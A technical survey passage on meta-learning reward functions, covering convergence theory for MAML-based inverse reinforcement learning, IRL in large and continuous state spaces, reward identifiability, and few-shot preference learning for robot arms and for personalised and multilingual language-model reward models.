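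These gains depend on a known reward, which an IRL system does not have. A person would have to supply the new information instead, through further demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. For PEMIRL, the natural experiment would be to infer m from the first demonstration, then adjust m or the reward network by gradient steps on later demonstrations. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Ghasemipour and colleagues tried this or compared their encoder with a gradient-based meta-IRL method on the same tasks.

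## What has been proved about meta-learned rewards and about large state spaces

The guarantees for contextual IRL hold only for linear reward mappings in finite environments. Later theory has extended them separately to gradient-based meta-learning and to IRL in large or continuous environments.

### How fast MAML converges

MAML's outer loss is generally not convex for neural networks, so convergence proofs usually show only that MAML reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and gradient steps no longer lower the loss. The loss there may not be the lowest possible. At an ε-stationary point, the length of the gradient is at most ε.

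*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) gave the first convergence guarantee for MAML with non-convex losses. The proof assumes that each task's loss is twice differentiable, that its first and second derivatives change at limited rates, and that the gradients do not vary too much between tasks. Under these assumptions, MAML with one inner step reaches an ε-stationary point in a number of outer steps proportional to 1/ε².

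The number of tasks per step and the number of examples per task also have to grow as 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes four times as many steps and 16 times as much data per step, or 64 times as much data in total. If each task has only K examples for the inner step, the gradient is guaranteed to shrink only to a length proportional to 1/√K. Increasing K from one to four halves this length.

First-order MAML has another floor, which no amount of data removes. It is proportional to the inner step size and to how much the tasks' gradients differ. In the earlier two-task example, full MAML settled at 0.2, where the slope of the total loss after adaptation is zero, but first-order MAML settled at 0.5, where the slope is still 0.24.

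Fallah and colleagues also proposed a variant that keeps the full guarantee without computing second derivatives. To find the product of the Hessian H and a vector v, it compares the gradient slightly ahead of θ with the gradient slightly behind it:

Hv ≈ ( ∇L(θ + δv) − ∇L(θ − δv) ) / 2δ

Maximum entropy IRL fits this theory if the reward network is smooth and a planner computes exactly how often the policy visits each state. If these visit frequencies come from a partly trained policy, the gradient contains an error that the theorem does not account for.

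### Meta-learning a reward together with constraints

*Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) develops a convergence theory specifically for meta-IRL. The expert maximises total reward while keeping total cost within a budget. A drone, for example, might earn reward for reaching its destination and incur cost for hitting obstacles. The learner knows neither the reward function nor the cost function. All tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, but each has its own reward, cost and budget.

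The method learns starting parameters θ for the reward and ω for the cost. For task i, it adapts them to φ_i and η_i:

φ_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

η_i = the η that minimises G_i(η; φ_i) + (λ/2) ‖η − ω‖²

The loss L_i measures how improbable the expert's actions are under the current reward and cost. Minimising G_i raises the cost of whatever the current policy does more often than the expert does, and lowers the cost of whatever the expert does more often. The outer loop then adjusts θ and ω to reduce the average L_i(φ_i, η_i) over the training tasks.

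The reward adapts through a MAML step and the cost through implicit MAML. Using implicit MAML for both would have put a third optimisation problem inside the other two.

The outer gradient is hard to compute because η_i is the solution to an optimisation problem. The derivative of η_i contains an inverse Hessian, and the MAML step requires the derivative of that inverse. Liu and Zhu replaced the exact η_i with the result of K gradient steps and used a second iterative procedure to find the product with the inverse Hessian. For the remaining second derivatives, they used the same ahead-and-behind formula as Fallah and colleagues.

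According to the paper, the algorithm comes within ε of a stationary point after a number of outer steps proportional to 1/(Bε²), where B is the number of tasks per step. Four other errors shrink as either iterative procedure runs for more steps, as δ gets smaller, and as the number of demonstrations per training task grows.

The proof supports convergence but not this rate. It bounds the average gradient length over N steps, apart from the four further errors, by

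√( C₁/N^(1−ρ) + C₂/(BN) )

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ρ, between ½ and 1, sets how quickly the outer step size decreases. The last step of the proof shows that N must be at least of order 1/ε² for this bound to fall below ε. It does not show that so few steps are enough. The first term requires more than order 1/ε⁴ steps. With ρ = 0.6, ε = 0.1 and all constants equal to 1, the stated formula gives 100 steps, but the bound only falls to 0.1 after about 100,000. Fallah and colleagues obtained their faster rate by enlarging the batches as ε shrinks, whereas B can stay fixed here.

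The theorem allows non-linear rewards, but the reward and its first four derivatives with respect to the parameters must stay within fixed limits. A network with smooth activation functions and bounded weights meets this condition. The networks in the experiments used ReLU, an activation function with a corner where the second derivative does not exist, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. A cost of zero everywhere also meets the conditions, so the theorem applies to meta-learning a reward alone.

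### Why a stationary point may be a poor reward

Suppose a program represents the difference in reward between options A and B as the product uv of two weights, like a tiny two-layer network. The expert picks A 75 percent of the time, and the model gives A the probability p. The derivatives of the loss are

(p − 0.75)v with respect to u

(p − 0.75)u with respect to v

Both are zero at u = v = 0, so an inner gradient step changes nothing and the outer gradient is also zero. At this point, the model gives A a probability of 50 percent for every expert. Training from random weights would usually move away from such a point, but a theorem about stationary points does not rule out ending there.

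With a linear reward, the gradient is the difference between the policy's and the expert's feature expectations, so a gradient near zero means the policy earns nearly as much as the expert. With a neural network, a similar difference is multiplied by the network's derivatives, which can cancel it, so the gradient can be near zero even when the policy earns much less than the expert.

This explains why Liu and Zhu proved different guarantees for linear and non-linear rewards on a new task. All the guarantees use a distance between experts, which adds up the absolute differences in the share of discounted time that two experts spend on each state-action pair. The distance ranges from 0 to 2. Liu and Zhu measured behaviour rather than rewards because different reward functions can describe the same task.

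For non-linear rewards, the length of the gradient on the new task is at most a constant times the sum of three quantities:

- the ε reached in training
- the new expert's average distance from the training experts
- the new expert's distance from the training experts' averaged behaviour

For linear rewards and costs, the same sum also bounds the difference in true reward between the adapted policy and the expert. Another theorem shows that a non-linear reward fits the new task nearly as well as possible, but only if the starting parameters are close to the best ones for the training tasks. The convergence theorem does not establish that they are close, so the two results cannot be combined.

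The bound can be large even for tasks that look easy. Suppose one training expert is always in the kitchen, another is always in the bedroom, and a new expert spends half its time in each room. The new expert matches their averaged behaviour but is at distance 1 from each. In a continuous environment, two experts that follow fixed paths one centimetre apart share no states, so their distance is 2, the maximum. This bound also gets worse with every distant training task, whereas the bound for generalized policy improvement in contextual IRL depends only on the nearest training context.

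The bounds do not include the number of demonstrations for the new task. The proofs treat the average result of adapting to a few demonstrations as equal to the result of adapting to the expert's exact behaviour. The two results generally differ, so the theorems do not show that one or two demonstrations are enough. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2021) analyses recurring and unseen tasks for MAML in general.

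#### One demonstration per new task

In practice, one demonstration worked well. Liu and Zhu tested the method on a drone and three simulated robots, using 50 training tasks and 10 new tasks for each. Each training task had one demonstration for the inner loop and 50 or 64 for the outer loop. The drone had to reach a destination without hitting an obstacle, and the positions of both varied. The simulated robots had to hold a target speed without breaking a constraint, such as a limit on how high the Half-Cheetah could raise its front tip.

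The table gives success rates for the drone and average total reward for the other robots. The reward-only method combines MAML with maximum entropy IRL, as MandRIL does.

| Robot | Meta-learned reward and cost | Pretraining on all tasks | No earlier tasks | Meta-learned reward only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 96% | 71% | 62% | 45% | 100% |
| Swimmer | 323 | 199 | 76 | 114 | 376 |
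| Half-Cheetah | 229 | 157 | 61 | 108 | 264 |
| Walker | 712 | 312 | 145 | 166 | 752 |

The comparison with pretraining is the most informative, since both methods learned rewards and costs from the same tasks. The reward-only method violated constraints at rates of 31 to 42 percent, and the full method at rates of 0 to 4 percent. In the simulated robot tasks a violation ended the episode, so the reward-only method's low scores partly reflect its lack of a cost function. The drone figures come from a simulator, but the researchers also flew the learned policy on a real drone.

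*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves a convergence theorem for its meta-learned prior. Its inner loop estimates each gradient from a single trajectory of the current policy, so it doesn't have to compute exactly how often the policy visits each state. It still needs a policy for the current reward.

### IRL when the number of states grows

The theory of large state spaces has concentrated on single tasks and linear rewards. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, studied linear MDPs, in which d known features φ(s, a) determine both the reward and the dynamics:

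r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

The learner knows neither θ nor μ. In the simplest case, the features are nonnegative and add up to 1, and each feature has its own probability distribution over next states. An action with features (0.9, 0.1) draws the next state from the first distribution with probability 0.9 and from the second with probability 0.1. Even if there are infinitely many states, each next state is drawn from one of only d distributions.

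Many theorists avoid choosing between equivalent rewards by trying to learn the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert optimal. Lazzati and colleagues proved that the expert samples this requires grow at least in proportion to the number of states, even in a linear MDP. This holds even if the expert never acts at random and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state. The feasible set depends on the expert's choices throughout the environment, and a choice in one state need not reveal the choice in another. With infinitely many states, the task is impossible unless the learner already knows the expert's policy.

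A linear feasible set can also be useless. Suppose each state offers one action with a feature of 1 and another with a feature of −1. If the expert picks the first action in one state and the second action in another, no positive or negative weight explains both choices, so the only feasible reward is zero everywhere.

#### Judging a given reward

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no question of membership with a score. The incompatibility of a reward r with the expert is

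(value of the best policy under r) − (value of the expert's policy under r)

For a single task, this is the loss that Belogolovsky and colleagues minimised. In an example from the paper, an expert chooses a muffin over cake and soup. The expert's true reward and three alternatives are:

| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Incompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
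| Muffin and cake swapped | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Preferences reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cake bad, soup good | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three alternative rewards, although swapping the muffin and the cake is only a tiny mistake. The score distinguishes that swap from the complete reversal. But the last reward gets the same score as the swap, because an expert who always eats the muffin reveals nothing about how cake compares with soup.

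Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without any reward. For each candidate reward, it then estimates the best achievable value from the exploration data and the expert's value from the demonstrations, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. For episodes of H steps, an accuracy of ε and a failure probability of δ, the required amounts of data grow as follows, ignoring constants and some logarithms:

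- expert trajectories: H³d · log(1/δ) / ε²
- exploration episodes: H⁵d · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

With H = 10, d = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, these come to about 120,000 trajectories and 52 million episodes. Both numbers are large, but neither depends on the number of states, which can be infinite.

CATY-IRL evaluates candidate rewards but doesn't search for them, so another method has to propose them. A meta-learned model could propose them, but CATY-IRL's guarantee for infinite state spaces covers only rewards that are linear in the known features. Lazzati and colleagues also described the assumptions of linear MDPs as too strong for many real applications, and they ran no experiments.

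They suggested extending the approach to general function approximation, imperfect experts and data collected in advance. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) presents compatibility as a general framework for IRL. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers IRL with an entropy term, which includes maximum entropy IRL.

### Continuous states with unknown dynamics

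In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) considered problems where the state can be any number between −1 and 1 and there are finitely many actions. The learner knows the expert's policy exactly and can sample the next state for any state and action.

They write the dynamics and the reward as sums of basis functions, such as sine and cosine waves, so the reward can be a complicated non-linear function of the state while remaining linear in its weights. If any reward explains the expert, some combination of the basis functions does too. Their algorithm estimates the dynamics with k basis functions, then finds reward weights by linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints.

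With high probability, the resulting reward makes the expert's policy strictly optimal. The number of samples needed grows roughly as k², and it also grows as the expert's advantage over other actions shrinks. In tests with random polynomial dynamics, the failure rate varied with the amount of data as predicted.

The main obstacle is the number of dimensions in the state. The program checks the expert's advantage on a grid of states, and with a spacing of 0.05 it needs 40 points for one dimension and 40⁶, or about 4 billion, for six. Dexter and colleagues showed that this growth disappears if the dimensions evolve independently, since the program can solve a separate small problem for each dimension and add up the rewards. Joints of a robot arm that push on one another do not meet this condition.

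Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, allowed actions to be continuous as well. They assumed that small changes in the state or action cause only small changes in the distribution of next states. Their method looks for a cost c, the negative of a reward, together with a function u that estimates the lowest total cost from each state. It imposes two conditions, each with a tolerance of ε:

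- no action anywhere can lead to a total cost below u
- the expert's actions reach u

If both hold, the expert is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal under the learned cost. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 11ε. The method does not have to solve the MDP repeatedly for different candidate costs.

There are infinitely many states and actions, so the program checks a random sample of them. The required sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the state and action together have eight dimensions, halving the permitted error takes about 256 times as many samples. Kamoutsi and colleagues considered the approach attractive for small and medium-sized problems. Their main sampling theorem applies when the dynamics and the expert's policy are known, and they derive further error bounds for when only demonstrations and a simulator are available.

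The cost must be a weighted sum of chosen basis functions. If these fit the problem badly, the smallest achievable tolerance stays large, which is a sign that more are needed.

### When experts determine the reward

None of these results shows that the learned reward is the true one. Kamoutsi and colleagues add a constraint that excludes constant costs, but shaped versions of a valid cost still satisfy it.

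For an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model exactly, the possible rewards have a simple form:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

The last two terms are reward shaping, so V can be any function of the state. An environment with 100 states therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) study when further evidence can settle which of the rewards consistent with an expert's behavior is the true one. Observing experts who have the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant.

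Suppose an agent in room X or Y can stay or go to the other room, with γ = 0.9. Choosing V(X) = 0 and V(Y) = 1 adds these amounts to the reward:

| Action | Added where "go" always works | Added where "go" works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 |
| Go from X | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Stay in Y | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Go from Y | 1 | 0.55 |

Adding the middle column doesn't change the expert's behaviour where "go" always works. It would change behaviour where "go" works only half the time, so observing an expert there can rule out this addition. In this example, only constants can be added without changing behaviour in either environment.

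The environments have to differ enough. If they differ only in the consequences of one action in one of 100 states, observing the second expert removes only one of the 100 free numbers. Differences in the dynamics in many places remove more.

Many tasks with different rewards in one environment do not help in the same way, because each task has its own unknown V. Fifty tasks in an environment with 100 states leave 5,000 free numbers instead of 100. Liu and Zhu's theory covers this situation, since all its tasks share the same dynamics. Their cost function adds another ambiguity. The expert's policy depends only on the reward minus the cost, so adding the same function to both leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers IRL with constraints.

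Meta-learning selects one of the equivalent rewards through its starting point. The choice can be sensible, for example if the starting point favours rewards for objects over rewards for particular positions. But if the outer loss only measures how well a reward predicts behaviour in the training environment, it gives no reason to prefer the true reward.

A better test would be to adapt a reward to demonstrations in one environment and compute the outer loss in another that has the same reward but different dynamics. The SpriteWorld experiments came close by scoring the adapted rewards on rearranged maps.

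### Combining all three conditions

A theorem for the proposal of Belogolovsky and colleagues would have to cover gradient-based meta-learning, neural-network rewards and an infinite state space together.

| Theory | Gradient-based meta-learning | Permitted rewards | Infinite state space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallah and colleagues | yes | any model with a smooth loss | not specific to MDPs |
| Liu and Zhu | yes | smooth networks with bounded weights | only with exact policies |
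| Lazzati and colleagues | no | linear in known features | yes, in linear MDPs |
| Dexter and colleagues | no | linear in basis functions | yes, but practical mainly in one dimension |
| Kamoutsi and colleagues | no | linear in basis functions | yes, but practical only in few dimensions |

Liu and Zhu come closest. Their formulas use integrals over states and actions, so they don't require finite state or action spaces. But every gradient depends on the optimal policy for the current reward and cost, and the theorem has no error term for an approximate one. Each outer step fits the cost function four times per task, so with ten gradient steps per fit, the program needs about 40 optimal policies for every task in the batch. In a continuous environment, it has to approximate each one by reinforcement learning.

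The ahead-and-behind formula can magnify the resulting errors because it divides the difference between two gradients by 2δ. If each gradient is off by 0.001 and δ is 0.01, the second-order term can be off by 0.1. Reducing δ makes the formula more accurate with exact policies but increases the effect of errors in approximate ones. A proof for continuous environments would have to show how accurate the policies must be for the outer loop to converge. Even such a proof would guarantee only a stationary point, which need not be a good reward when the reward is a neural network.

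## Meta-learned reward models from preferences, in robots and language models

Liu and Zhu's method needs a policy for every gradient because maximum entropy IRL compares the expert's behavior with everything else the agent could have done. The partition function Z sums over all those alternatives. If a person instead chooses between two alternatives, the sum has only two terms, and computing it doesn't require a planner. Researchers used such comparisons in 2022 to apply MAML to neural-network rewards for robot arms, and in 2026 to do the same for language models.

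### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning starts from pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, or pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a record of which one a person preferred. The usual model of the choice is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / ( exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) )

R(τ) is the total reward of a clip or the score of an answer. The earlier choice between A and B had this form. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, as in maximum entropy IRL.

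Suppose a reward network gives a total of 1 to a clip in which a robot touches a door handle and 2 to a clip in which it misses. A person prefers the first clip, a choice to which the model gave a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each clip's total is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 for the preferred clip and −0.73 for the other. If a step of size one moved the totals directly, they would become 1.73 and 1.27, and the probability would rise to 61 percent. In practice, the program backpropagates these two gradients through the network.

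This calculation uses no policy or transition probabilities, so the program can adapt the reward without solving an MDP. The loss is also smooth, as full MAML requires.

Comparisons don't fully determine the reward, because adding a constant to every step changes the totals of equal-length clips by the same amount. But they can rule out some shaped rewards. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) to a clip's total. This generally differs between two clips, so it changes the predicted preference. That helps only if people judge what happened in the clip rather than how promising its last moment looks.

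The drawback is that the answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration records a choice at every step.

### Robot arms and a few hundred answers

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) builds on PEBBLE, which learns a reward for one task at a time from comparisons. PEBBLE had used up to 50,000 comparisons for a single task in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, far more than anyone would answer. Hejna and Sadigh used MAML to learn the reward network's initial weights from ten earlier tasks, then adapted the network to a new task.

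Each of the earlier tasks had 25 variations with different object positions, and each variation had 6,000 comparisons between 25-step clips, for a total of 1.5 million comparisons. A program produced the answers from the tasks' true rewards, so they took little effort to collect, but someone must already have written those rewards. Hejna and Sadigh suggested that comparisons could also come from behaviour alone, by treating the policy for a task as better at that task than the policies for other tasks.

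On a new task, the reward and the policy learn in turns:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program stores what happens.
2. Every few thousand steps, a person or a program answers a batch of comparisons. The program chooses pairs on which three copies of the reward network disagree.
3. The reward network returns to its meta-learned starting point and adapts to all the answers collected so far.
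4. The policy trains on the stored steps, with rewards from the adapted network.

The reset in the third operation matters because the set of answers keeps growing. When Hejna and Sadigh kept training the network without resetting it, the results were worse, though generally still better than PEBBLE's.

They tested six new tasks with a twentieth of PEBBLE's original feedback. This ranged from 200 comparisons for closing a window or a door to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a target area. The policies solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, and did as well as policies trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few comparisons.

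The experiments do not show how much of this is due to MAML, since no baseline pretrained the reward on all the earlier tasks jointly and then fine-tuned it. Judging from other experiments, joint training might well have done worse, because the agent could not see the goal's position and so the tasks conflict, as the sine waves did.

#### Human answers and a real arm

The method needed so few comparisons that a person could answer them. One user who knew the benchmarks trained policies on four tasks by answering 36 to 100 comparisons for each. The robot learned to close a window with the meta-learned reward but not with PEBBLE. PEBBLE made progress on closing a door because slamming the arm into the door is enough. The meta-learned reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, a behavior carried over from other tasks that was unnecessary for this one.

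People found many comparisons hard to answer because the pairs that produced the most disagreement among the networks often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip questions and chose more pairs at random. In a test with four users, performance dropped only when fewer than about 75 percent of the answers agreed with the true reward.

They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka Panda arm. With the meta-learned reward, the arm ended an average of 5.6 to 6.1 centimetres from the target when reaching for a point, compared with 10.5 to 12.9 for PEBBLE. For pushing a block, the averages at the two goal positions were 5.6 and 18.8 centimetres, compared with 17.3 and 28.0 for PEBBLE. None of these averages meets the researchers' own success criteria of 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing.

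These results date from 2022 and concern low-dimensional states, such as the positions of the gripper and the objects. For such states, they avoid MandRIL's main obstacle. The states are continuous, the reward is a neural network, the dynamics are unknown, and adapting the reward takes no planning. The policy still must learn each new task from scratch by trial and error.

### Each user as a task

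Language model developers have used the same comparison model for years in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They usually use one reward model for everyone, so it averages over people who disagree.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each user as a MAML task. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives user i the reward

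r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ₁(x, y) + w_i2 φ₂(x, y)

for answer y to prompt x. The base rewards φ₁ and φ₂ are learned functions that all users share, and only the two weights are personal. The inner loop takes one gradient step on the weights. The outer loop updates both the starting weights and the base rewards. This is close to ANIL, the variant of MAML that adapts only a network's last layer.

Suppose φ₁ is higher for concise answers and φ₂ for friendly ones, although learned functions may not have such clear meanings. Both weights start at 0.5. A user prefers an answer that scores 1 more on φ₁ and 2 less on φ₂ than the alternative. The difference in reward is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the model gave the user's choice a probability of 38 percent. A step of size 0.2 changes the weights to about 0.62 and 0.25, which raises the probability to 53 percent.

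The adapted reward is therefore linear in the base rewards, which can themselves be non-linear in the text. This class of rewards is very small. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change which answer scores higher, so only the ratio between a user's weights and their signs affect how answers are ranked. Adding more base rewards did not noticeably improve results in the tests.

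#### Giving hard users more weight

An average over users can look good while the model fails people with unusual tastes. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each user's outer loss L_i by

σ( (L_i − t) / s )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), t is a threshold that separates the harder half of the batch from the easier half, and s controls how gradual the change is. With s = 0.5, t = 0.7 and two users whose losses are 0.9 and 0.5, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. The harder user's loss counts one and a half times as much as the other's. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of users instead of the harder half lowered overall accuracy, and did not help the hardest users either.

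#### Small gains in accuracy

The tests used two datasets of human choices. PRISM contains conversations between 1,287 users and language models, with an average of six conversations per user. In the Reddit dataset, 40 annotators each judged thousands of pairs of post summaries. Cai and colleagues trained on half of the users and adapted to the other half. For Reddit, they limited the data to 100 comparisons per training user and 50 per new user. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

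| Method | PRISM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| GPO, which takes earlier choices as input | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| VPL, which encodes earlier choices as a user code | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| LoRe, which learns each user's weights without meta-learning | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of the user | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 |
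| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 |

Most of the competing methods used the older embeddings (lists of numbers that a pretrained model computes for a text), so the second-to-last row is the fairer comparison. The method in that row beats a single model for everyone by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. The gains are consistent over 20 random splits of the users, but small.

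The ablations on PRISM are more informative about meta-learning. Training the weights separately for each user lowered accuracy for new users from 64.9 to 63.1 percent, which is worse than not personalising at all. Accuracy fell to 63.8 percent when one network replaced the two base rewards and both loops updated it, and to 64.5 percent without the extra emphasis on hard users. With so little data per person, personalisation needed meta-learning to improve accuracy, and even then the gain was small.

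Cai and colleagues also report 37.9 percent accuracy on the worst tenth of new users, compared with 37.2 percent without the emphasis on hard users. Both are below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Much of the shortfall may be luck, since the worst tenth are selected by their scores on the same test. If a model were right 65 percent of the time for everyone and each user had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 37 percent. These scores are weak evidence that some people's preferences are especially hard to learn.

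### Each language as a task

People have labelled large sets of comparisons for only a few languages. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of a MAML-based method that transfers what a model learns from these sets to languages with as few as 100 comparisons.

MAML-RLHF meta-learns a reward model, which adapts to a new language by gradient steps on the Bradley–Terry loss. The language model then trains on the adapted reward by reinforcement learning.

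MAML-DPO skips the reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats the language model itself as a reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces answer y, π₀ is the same probability before preference training, and β sets the scale of the reward. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the model's own probabilities. Adapting to a new language then changes the policy directly and needs no reinforcement learning afterwards.

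The main experiments used Okapi, a dataset with about 42,000 comparisons per language. Lin and colleagues used MAML to meta-train on four Romance languages, then adapted to a fifth or to a language from another family. They compared this with two baselines, one trained jointly on the same four languages before the same adaptation and one trained only on the new language. The following table gives win rates against the untrained model for Gemma 3, a language model with 270 million parameters, after adaptation to 100 comparisons. A win rate of 50 percent means no improvement.

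| New language | MAML-RLHF | Joint RLHF | New language only, RLHF | MAML-DPO | Joint DPO | New language only, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.2 | 64.6 | 49.1 | 66.9 | 66.3 | 53.8 |
| Catalan | 63.3 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| Romanian | 85.2 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 79.8 | 59.5 | 51.6 |
| Arabic | 76.9 | 59.3 | 50.7 | 75.4 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
| Slovak | 77.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
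| Indonesian | 82.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 63.6 | 49.0 |

For French and Catalan, joint training does nearly as well as MAML, but the gap is much larger for Romanian, Arabic and Indonesian. This fits the pattern from MandRIL and the sine waves, where joint training did badly when tasks differed a lot. Romanian fits less well, because it is a Romance language like French and Catalan.

More data for the new language affected the two models differently. With 100 examples in French, BLOOM (7.1 billion parameters) won 59.9 percent of comparisons after MAML-DPO and 58.5 percent after joint training. With 40,000 examples, joint training beat MAML-DPO by 2 to 3 points in French, Catalan and Romanian. With Gemma, MAML-DPO still beat joint training in all three languages at 40,000 examples, and its lead in French had grown from 0.6 points to 9.8. Only BLOOM's results match those from SpriteWorld, where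 a good starting point mattered less when there was plenty of data.

Surprisingly, the choice of training languages made little difference. BLOOM adapted to French about equally well after training on a Romance group, a group with Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or a group with Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. General features of a good answer may transfer between languages more than grammatical features do.

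MAML-RLHF also meta-trains a model on examples of good answers before it trains the reward model, and the small model's policy starts from that meta-trained model. Its win rates therefore combine the effects of a better reward and a better starting policy. Wang, Li and Chan's lane-changing experiment has the same confound.

#### What the theorems cover

Lin and colleagues proved convergence for rewards that are linear in fixed features. If the inner step size α is small and the comparisons in every language vary in all the features, the outer loss has a single lowest point. The algorithm is then supposed to come, on average, within

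2ασ / m

of that point, where σ measures how much the languages' gradients differ and m how sharply the outer loss curves. This avoids the problem of poor stationary points, but only by giving up the neural-network rewards of the experiments. With the amount of inner data that the theorem prescribes, one term in the proof also stays proportional to σ instead of ασ, so the stated accuracy seems to require more inner data.

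Two further results concern the number of steps that adaptation takes. MAML takes fewer steps than joint training only if its starting point lies in a favourable direction from the joint one, and the saving is then roughly proportional to α. The saving is larger compared with training on the new language alone, but Lin and colleagues point out that any training on other languages would bring most of it. Both proofs subtract one worst-case estimate from another, so they show that MAML has the better guarantee under these conditions but don't prove that it is faster.

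Using first-order MAML kept the additional computation modest. Meta-training BLOOM with MAML-DPO took 23 hours on one H200 GPU, the same as joint training, and adapting it to 100 comparisons took half an hour.

### Putting the examples in the prompt

A language model can also adapt without gradient steps, by reading a user's earlier choices in its prompt. This serves the same purpose as the encoders in PEMIRL and SMILe. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. Each training example contains a few of a user's labelled choices and a new pair of answers, and the model learns to favour the answer this user would prefer.

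Real choices grouped by user are scarce, so Singh and colleagues generated over a million artificial ones. They used language models to simulate users of different ages, locations and genders, and refined each user's description until it implied consistent choices. On general questions from 1,500 such users, the method's answers beat the original model's 82.6 percent of the time. When the model wrote a description of the user before answering, it won 90.3 percent of the time, about as often as the original model did when given the true description.

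The method also won 68 percent of comparisons with the original model in a test with 50 real people. It is unclear how much of that comes from personalisation, because the test did not include a model with ordinary preference training. With artificial users, such a model, apparently without any user's examples, already won 72.4 percent of comparisons with the original model.

#### Reading the answers but not the labels

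In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models of this kind by swapping the preferred and rejected labels on a user's earlier choices. About 86 percent of the initially correct predictions stayed the same. This is a weakness because a user with the opposite taste should often get the opposite prediction, though not always, since some answers appeal to nearly everyone.

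The models did use the examples. On one dataset, training accuracy was 48 percent without them and 97 percent with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts in the content of the examples, such as which questions a user had asked, and made little use of which answer the user had chosen.

Their remedy brings back the gradient step. For each earlier choice, the program changes a weight matrix W inside the model:

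W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The lists k⁺ and k⁻ describe the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. If a new answer resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one, the update adds more of v to the model's output for it. For example, if k⁺ = (1, 0), k⁻ = (0, 1) and the new answer is (0.9, 0.1), the update adds 0.8η times v. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the model's output now depends on them.

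This formula is exactly one gradient step on a simple loss, and an outer loop trains the rest of the model to predict held-out choices after the step. Wang and colleagues call the method test-time training, but it has the same two loops as MAML. Their method was up to 5.85 points more accurate than the methods they compared it with. They argue that other methods that adapt a model's parameters need compute-heavy backpropagation and can overfit. This objection applies less to Meta Reward Modeling, which changes only two numbers per user.

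#### A limit that one gradient step shares

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a very simple in-context learner, a transformer with one linear attention layer, can still make wrong predictions for some users even with unlimited comparisons.

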